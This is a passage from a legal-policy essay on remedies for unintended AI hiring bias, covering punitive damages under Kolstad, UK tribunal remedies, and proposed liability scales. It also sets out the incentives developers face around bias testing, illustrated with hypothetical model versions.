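### When an employer deserves punishment

Title VII allows punitive damages for intentional discrimination only if the employer also acted with malice or "reckless indifference" to the victim's federal rights. The Supreme Court explained this requirement in *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999). Carole Kolstad and a male colleague applied for the same promotion, and he got it. She argued that her bosses had chosen him before the formal selection began. A jury found sex discrimination and awarded her $52,718 in back pay, but the trial judge refused to let it consider punitive damages.

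An appeals court agreed with the judge because it thought punitive damages required "egregious" misconduct. The Supreme Court rejected that test and looked at the employer's state of mind. To be liable for punitive damages, an employer must have discriminated despite seeing a risk that it was breaking federal law. Knowing that it was treating men and women differently is not enough, since it may have sincerely believed that an exception applied.

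Under this standard, a developer that openly uses sex to improve its predictions could owe compensatory damages but not punitive ones if it honestly thought this was legal. It would be hard to believe that a company with lawyers thought so, given that the Court decided *Manhart* in 1978. If a lawyer had warned the developer and it had released the model anyway, a jury could award punitive damages.

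The Court also protected employers from punitive damages when a manager discriminates contrary to the company's good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII, but victims can still seek back pay and compensatory damages. It worried that employers would otherwise avoid learning about the law, because their knowledge could later help to prove recklessness. Developers have a similar reason to avoid testing their systems for bias.

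### British law and American housing law

Britain once separated intent from effect even more sharply. Its sex and race discrimination Acts of the 1970s barred damages for indirect discrimination if the employer proved that it had not intended to treat the claimant unfavourably because of sex or race. Regulations relaxed the rule for sex in 1996, and the Equality Act 2010 removed the rule for race.

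Under section 124 of the Equality Act 2010, an employment tribunal can declare the parties' rights, recommend steps to the employer and award compensation. If indirect discrimination was unintended, the tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it awards compensation. According to the section's explanatory notes, compensation should put the claimant in the position she would have been in without the discrimination, and can cover injury to feelings.

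In *Wisbey v Commissioner of the City of London Police* (2021), the Court of Appeal held that the rule on unintended discrimination affects only the order in which a tribunal considers the remedies. Mr Wisbey was a police officer with defective colour vision, which affects about 8% of men and 0.25% of women. His force stopped him from driving rapid-response cars. The tribunal found that this was unjustified indirect sex discrimination, but that the force had not known its rule disadvantaged men. The Court of Appeal said that tribunals should normally compensate people for losses they prove, even when the discrimination was unintended. Wisbey received no compensation because he had no evidence that the driving ban had hurt his feelings. A separate ban on carrying firearms, which the tribunal had found lawful, had upset him instead.

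British tribunals can also infer intention more readily than American judges can under *Feeney*. The tribunal in Wisbey's case cited a case in which an employer refused Muslim staff time off for Eid. The employer had no racist motive but knew what the refusal would mean for them, and in that sense it intended the result. An employer that kept using version D after learning of the gap would probably have intended the gap in the same sense.

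But British tribunals can now recommend only steps that reduce the harm to the claimant. Until 2015, they could also recommend changes that would help other people, such as retraining an employer's whole workforce, and that power would be useful against biased software. A tribunal that ruled against version B could compensate the woman who sued, but it could hardly recommend a new model for the sake of future applicants.

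American housing law gives victims of unintended discrimination stronger remedies than employment law does. In lawsuits, the Fair Housing Act allows actual and punitive damages for any "discriminatory housing practice", with no exception for disparate impact. In 2020, HUD tried to narrow the remedies in its own administrative cases by seeking civil penalties for discriminatory effects only if the respondent had been found liable for intentional housing discrimination in the previous five years. HUD (2023) dropped this limit, reasoning that Congress had restricted the remedies for disparate impact in employment but chosen not to do so in housing. HUD's 2026 proposal to delete its rules on discriminatory effects would not change the remedies in the statute.

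If SafeRent had lost at trial, Mary Louis could have claimed compensation for her distress and for the extra $200 a month she paid for another flat, without proving intent. A woman who lost a job because of an equally unintentional bias could get back pay but nothing for distress. This difference is hard to justify, because the distress is the same and intent should matter much more for punishing a company than for compensating its victims.

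### Proposals for changing the law

Texas's AI statute punishes only intended bias, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants to bring Title VII close to the same standard. A company can obey such a rule by not choosing to discriminate, and the rule gives no one a reason to adjust results by race. But it would leave the women whom version B rejected without a remedy, and give the developer little reason to find out what was wrong. If most bias in AI is emergent, a rule about intent would not cover most of it.

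Banks and colleagues would instead strengthen **liability for unjustified results**. The company chose the model, profits from it and can replace it, while the applicant usually doesn't know it exists. Apart from the constitutional dispute, the main difficulty is deciding which results should be equal. Suppose 500 of 1,000 male applicants and 300 of 1,000 female applicants have the experience a job requires. A model passes 80% of the applicants with that experience and 20% of those without it, regardless of sex.

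| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants who pass | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 100 of 500 | 140 of 700 |
| All applicants who pass | 500 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 |
| Share of passing applicants who are suitable | 80% | 63% |

The model makes each kind of mistake equally often for men and women. But women's pass rate is only 0.76 times men's, which fails the four-fifths rule. A woman who passes is also less likely to be suitable than a man who passes. Equalising the pass rates would make the error rates unequal, unless the model was no better than chance. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that disparate impact law gives little guidance on such trade-offs.

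They also think the trade-offs will become harder. In the 1960s, removing a needless barrier often made hiring both fairer and more accurate. A very accurate model may instead widen the gap between groups, because it detects more of the effects of past inequality. This doesn't excuse version B, because equal numbers of men and women were suitable for that job and a fairer model made no more mistakes.

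Under a **negligence** standard, liability would depend on how carefully the company behaved. In *Negligent Discrimination* (1993), the law professor David Oppenheimer argued that employers should be liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against discrimination they know about or should know about. American courts already apply a similar standard when one employee harasses another. Stephanie Bornstein went further in *Reckless Discrimination* (2017), arguing that an employer discriminates intentionally if it disregards a well-documented risk of bias that it could cheaply reduce. Victims could then claim compensatory and perhaps punitive damages.

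Bornstein was mainly concerned with managers' unconscious bias, but her argument also applies well to an employer that screens CVs with a language model. Researchers have published many experiments that reveal bias in such models, and an employer can easily test for it by swapping the names on a few thousand CVs. Still, her proposal is hard to reconcile with *Feeney*, because if knowing about a gap doesn't amount to intent, ignoring the risk of one can hardly do so.

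Oppenheimer's version avoids that problem because it doesn't call carelessness intentional. Its weakness is the word "reasonable". If no developer tests for bias against disabled people, a court might conclude that it is reasonable not to. A careful company would also owe nothing, so a person its model wrongly rejected would bear the whole loss.

Under Ifeoma Ajunwa's **"discrimination per se"**, an applicant would point to a suspicious feature of a hiring system, and the employer would then have to use audit statistics to show that the system does not discriminate unlawfully. Ajunwa proposed this as a third kind of claim under Title VII and developed it in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020). The name comes from negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can count as negligence in itself. One of Ajunwa's examples, a platform that checks for gaps in employment,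 is very close to version C.

This would help applicants who know only that a company rejected them, but somebody would have to decide which features are suspicious. Almost every fact on a CV correlates with some protected characteristic, so a long list would force nearly every employer to defend itself. A short list would miss version B, whose bias comes from many weak proxies that look harmless individually.

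In an article for Brookings, Bains called for a new federal statute on disparate impact in AI. It would cover any automated system that makes or informs decisions about people's rights and opportunities, and it would let victims sue. Ideally, it would also require deployers to test for unequal effects and look for alternatives. Bains also wanted more money for the agencies that enforce civil rights.

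The strongest reason for such a law is that existing statutes leave large gaps. No federal law specifically prohibits disparate impact in health care, criminal justice or the sale of goods and services. Most companies that develop or use AI in these areas receive no federal funding, so Title VI doesn't apply to them. Hospitals that used Optum's algorithm might receive such funding, but a shop that used AI to set different prices for different customers probably would not.

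Critics say a new statute would raise costs and slow innovation. Bains replies that lenders already test their models for disparate impact, and that testing is a small part of their total costs. This argument is more persuasive for a bank than for a start-up with three employees. Congress has come fairly close to acting. In 2022, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that contained a ban on disparate impact. In June 2024, however, the drafters of its successor removed a nearly identical provision, civil rights groups objected, and the committee cancelled its session on the bill. A new statute would also have the same problems with evidence as the old doctrine, unless it gave claimants access to data.

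Kim and Eisler would start with **better detection** and leave the rules on liability alone. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* makes three proposals:

- Testers could send fictitious applications to a model. The Supreme Court let testers sue under the Fair Housing Act in 1982, even if they never meant to rent a home.
- Employers, lenders and landlords could report their algorithms' results by protected group, much as large employers already report the make-up of their workforce.
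- Regulators could demand a company's total results for each group without demanding its source code.

These measures would cost much less than a lawsuit, and they would help claimants under existing laws. But knowing about a bias doesn't compensate anyone for it. Kim and Eisler are also relying on disparate impact law, which the federal government is trying to narrow. And testers who only swap names would miss version C's effect on women, which shows up only in the results of real applicants, so the reporting duty is probably the most valuable of the three.

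Kim and Eisler complain that proposals for compulsory audits, including one by Ajunwa, assume that someone has already detected the discrimination. This criticism seems unfair, because an audit is one of the best ways to detect discrimination.

### A scale with four steps

Responsibility could depend on how a bias got into a model and why it stayed there. The scale below combines parts of the proposals above and does not describe current law. It applies only to gaps that a company cannot justify, unless the company chose to discriminate. For example, an employer that rejects applicants for lacking a necessary nursing licence would owe nothing.

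| The bias was | Example | What the claimant or regulator must establish | Consequences for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Version A | Someone built or configured the system to treat a group unequally | Repair, full compensation and punishment |
| Known and left in place | Version D | The company knew of the gap and had a reasonable way to reduce it | Repair, full compensation and a penalty that grows with delay |
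| Undetected for want of reasonable testing | Version B | A reasonable test would have revealed the gap | Repair and full compensation |
| Undetectable with reasonable care | Some forms of version C | The gap exists | Repair, and payment for lost earnings only |

In version A, the developer coded the age limit, so it should compensate the applicants and face punishment. An employer that didn't know about the limit would have to stop using the model. It might still owe applicants money under employment law, but it should be able to recover it from the developer. If the employer had asked for young staff, both companies chose the bias and deserve punishment. *Kolstad* offers a sensible exception to punishment for a company that made genuine efforts to prevent discrimination but whose engineer secretly added the limit. The company should still pay compensation, because the engineer was doing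 its work.

Under *Feeney*, the developer of version D probably didn't intend to discriminate, but it did more than make an innocent mistake. The scale puts it in a separate category, so nobody has to stretch the meaning of intent. A claimant would need different proof here: the test report or messages about it, and evidence that a better model was available. As with Upstart's lending model, the two sides might disagree about how much the fix would reduce accuracy.

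If retraining version D takes three months, the penalty should start only after that, but the developer should still compensate everyone the gap harmed. The developer should warn its customers immediately, and any customer that ignores the warning should share the liability from then on.

The developer of version B didn't know about its gap but could easily have found it. A comparison of 1,000 men and 1,000 women would detect a true gap of nine percentage points more than 99% of the time. Because the developer holds the records, it should have to prove that it tested. If it can't, a court should assume it didn't test. This borrows Ajunwa's idea of shifting the burden of proof but doesn't rely on a list of suspicious features. If a manager cancelled a test to avoid learning the result, the company should be treated as though it knew about the gap.

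Full compensation for version B would include damages for distress, which Title VII does not allow for disparate impact. Employers could reasonably object that a single careless release might affect thousands of applicants. Congress could cap these damages, as it did for intentional discrimination, and still require companies to pay something for harm other than lost wages.

Version C could belong in several places on the scale, depending on where its penalty for employment gaps came from. If an engineer wrote the penalty by hand, a careful developer would ask who has such gaps and would think of mothers and people who have been ill, without needing statistics. If the model learned the penalty from old data, the developer might not know it exists, but a test on enough real applicants would reveal its effect on women.

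Its effect on disabled people might be much harder to find. Suppose the developer has records for 2,000 applicants, only 100 of whom are known to be disabled. Even if the gap were as wide as version B's, where 30% of other applicants and 21% of disabled applicants pass, an ordinary significance test would miss it about half the time. A developer that tested and found nothing significant would have taken reasonable care, at least until it could get more data.

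### Would developers stop testing?

Under the scale, a developer faces punishment for leaving a known gap in place, so it might prefer not to know about one. An invented example shows how strong this temptation could be. A developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its new model has an unjustified gap. A test costs $50,000 and a repair costs $200,000. The developer will owe $2 million in compensation if anyone proves the gap, but there is only a 5% chance of that.

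If the developer doesn't test, its expected cost is 40% of 5% of $2 million, or $40,000. If it tests and repairs any gap it finds, its expected cost is $50,000 plus 40% of $200,000, or $130,000. The developer can therefore expect to save $90,000 by not testing.

A heavier penalty for known gaps solves only part of this problem. Once a developer has found a gap, ignoring it costs 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, which is less than a repair. If the law triples the penalty for known gaps, ignoring it costs $300,000 and the developer will repair the model. But a developer that never tests still expects to pay only $40,000, so the law also has to make not testing more expensive.

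Kim and Eisler's reporting duty could change developers' behaviour without any increase in damages, because it could raise the chance of detection. In this example, testing becomes the cheaper choice once outsiders have more than about a 16% chance of proving the gap.

**A duty to test** works more directly. If a regulator reliably fined developers $100,000 for skipping the test, the careless developer's expected cost would rise to $140,000. Earnest accepted such a duty in its settlement with Massachusetts, and the EU's AI Act will impose one on developers of hiring tools. But companies may run the easiest test that satisfies the rule. For example, a developer could check only for bias by sex and race, or use fictitious CVs that never include an employment gap. The regulator would need to specify which groups to compare, how many applicants to include and how often to repeat the test.

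**Credit for testing** is easier to enforce because companies have a reason to come forward with their results. The law varies in how much credit it gives. Under *Kolstad*, good-faith efforts protect a company from punitive damages but not from having to compensate victims. Texas lets some companies escape liability altogether for violations that their own tests uncover, which is too generous if people have already lost jobs. California's approach is better because it also considers how the company responded to the results.

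**Protected audits** go further by keeping the results out of court. Workday did something similar through lawyers' privilege, but that doesn't require a company to fix anything. Congress wrote a better rule for lenders in 1996, under which a lender can keep the results of certain self-tests for discrimination privileged if it takes appropriate corrective action over any likely violations. A similar rule for AI could require the developer to give a regulator the pass rates for each group, and to repair the model by a deadline or lose the protection.

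It seems best to combine a duty to test with protection from punishment for companies that repair the bias they find. These companies should still have to compensate the people harmed. A company that tests a model already in use may discover that it owes money to people it rejected last year, and this will discourage some companies from testing. But without compensation, those people would bear the loss themselves. Testing before release avoids most of this conflict because nobody has been rejected yet.

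### When nobody was at fault

A careful developer can still release a biased model. Suppose the true pass rates are 30% for men and 27% for women. A test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women would miss this gap about two-thirds of the time. If the developer tested properly and the gap emerged only after a year of use, somebody would have to bear the loss even though nobody had been careless.

Under a pure negligence rule, the rejected women would bear the cost. Title VII already protects them better, because an employer can owe back pay for disparate impact even if it was careful. The scale keeps that protection. The companies gained from using the model, and a developer with a hundred customers can spread the cost through its prices or buy insurance. An insurer would probably ask for test results before setting the premium, which would also be useful.

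If the employer again hires one in ten of the people it interviews, women lose about 1.5 jobs because of the three-point gap. At $40,000 per job, the loss is $60,000, or $30 for each of the 2,000 applications. That could add a lot to the price of a screening tool. But it comes to only about $82 for each of the 730 women the model rejected, and a lawsuit to distribute such small amounts might cost more than it delivered.

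For gaps this small, rejected applicants may benefit more from a second chance than from money. The developer could repair the model and rerun it on the old applications, and the employer could invite the people who now pass to interview for the next suitable vacancy. If managers had made the mistake, the employer could not redo thousands of their decisions so cheaply. Rerunning the model would help only if the employer had kept the applications and was still hiring. People who had lost earnings in the meantime should still be able to claim them.

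Some people would have no remedy under any of these rules. Banks and colleagues point out that models can create groups that no legislature has named. They quote Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who give web browser preference and apartment number as examples of characteristics that might define such a group. If a model rejected good applicants because of their browser, and browser use had no connection with race, sex or any other protected characteristic, discrimination law would not help them, even if the developer had known what the model was doing.
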